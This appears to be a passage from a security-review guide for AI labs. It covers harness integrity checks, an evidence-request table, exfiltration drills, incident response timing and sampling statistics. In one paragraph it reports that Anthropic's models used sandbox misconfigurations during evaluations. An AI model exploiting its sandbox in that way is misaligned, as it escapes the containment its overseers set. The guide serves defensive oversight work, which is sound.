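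3. **Have a second team repeat the results that support a release, on its own systems.** A compromised harness could pass the first two checks by sending false answers to the log. It comes third because it costs the most each time.

The outbound limit does not help with the second list. The mirror helps with both lists, because a malicious package can steal weights or change scores, so it is the best choice if the lab can fund only one project this year.

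### Evidence to ask for

The list of exceptions to the hypothetical lab's two-person rule shows that the rule protects nothing in interpretability research, even though it would look good in a published policy. A policy describes what a lab intends, and several of the incidents above happened despite good intentions. LiteLLM listed its exposed key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. Anthropic and Irregular both mistakenly believed their tests had no internet connection.

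Policies are useful because they give the reviewer something to check against. But the company writes the policy and can usually change it, while a failed connection test gives a result from a specific date.

| Ask for | Reassuring answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| An inventory made from the machines themselves | Exact versions, an owner for each tool, and outside evaluators' systems | A list copied from project documentation |
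| Packages installed for recent jobs that the reviewer picks | Digests that match the approved list | The lab chooses the jobs |
| Sandbox and network tests, including failures | Dated tests before each high-risk run, with repairs | One clean test from last year |
| An attempt to copy out a dummy file the size of a model | An alert or block well before the copy finishes | Nobody has tried |
| Alert response times | Drills at night and at weekends, with the slowest time included | Only an average |
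| Every current exception to a security rule | A reason, an approver and an expiry date for each | Permanent exceptions, or supposedly none |
| Proof that revoked keys no longer work | A failed login with the old key | A ticket marked "done" |
| Records behind one recent release decision | Somebody can trace the score back to the dataset, image and model | The image or the model's answers are missing |
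| Large outbound transfers over the last three months | Each one matches an approved job | Nobody kept the traffic records |

After any incident, the reviewer should ask how long the lab took to notice and how long it then took to act, because the two can be very different. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors obtained an API key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work, though nobody took any weights. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, which is excellent. But the route had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it only when an outsider reported it.

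Records of failures are often more convincing than a clean report. After its summer incidents, Anthropic said it had found various sandbox misconfigurations that its models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. That disclosure suggests Anthropic was checking for problems. A lab that has run thousands of evaluations and reports no misconfigurations, late responses or exceptions is probably not checking thoroughly.

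A reviewer can't check everything, but a random sample goes a long way. Suppose that 5% of a lab's research jobs use packages that nobody approved. If the reviewer picks 60 jobs at random, the chance of finding at least one of them is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

If all 60 are clean, the true rate is probably below 5%. That would be reassuring for ordinary research, but the reviewer should check every job that loads the lab's most valuable weights, because one malicious package there could compromise them.
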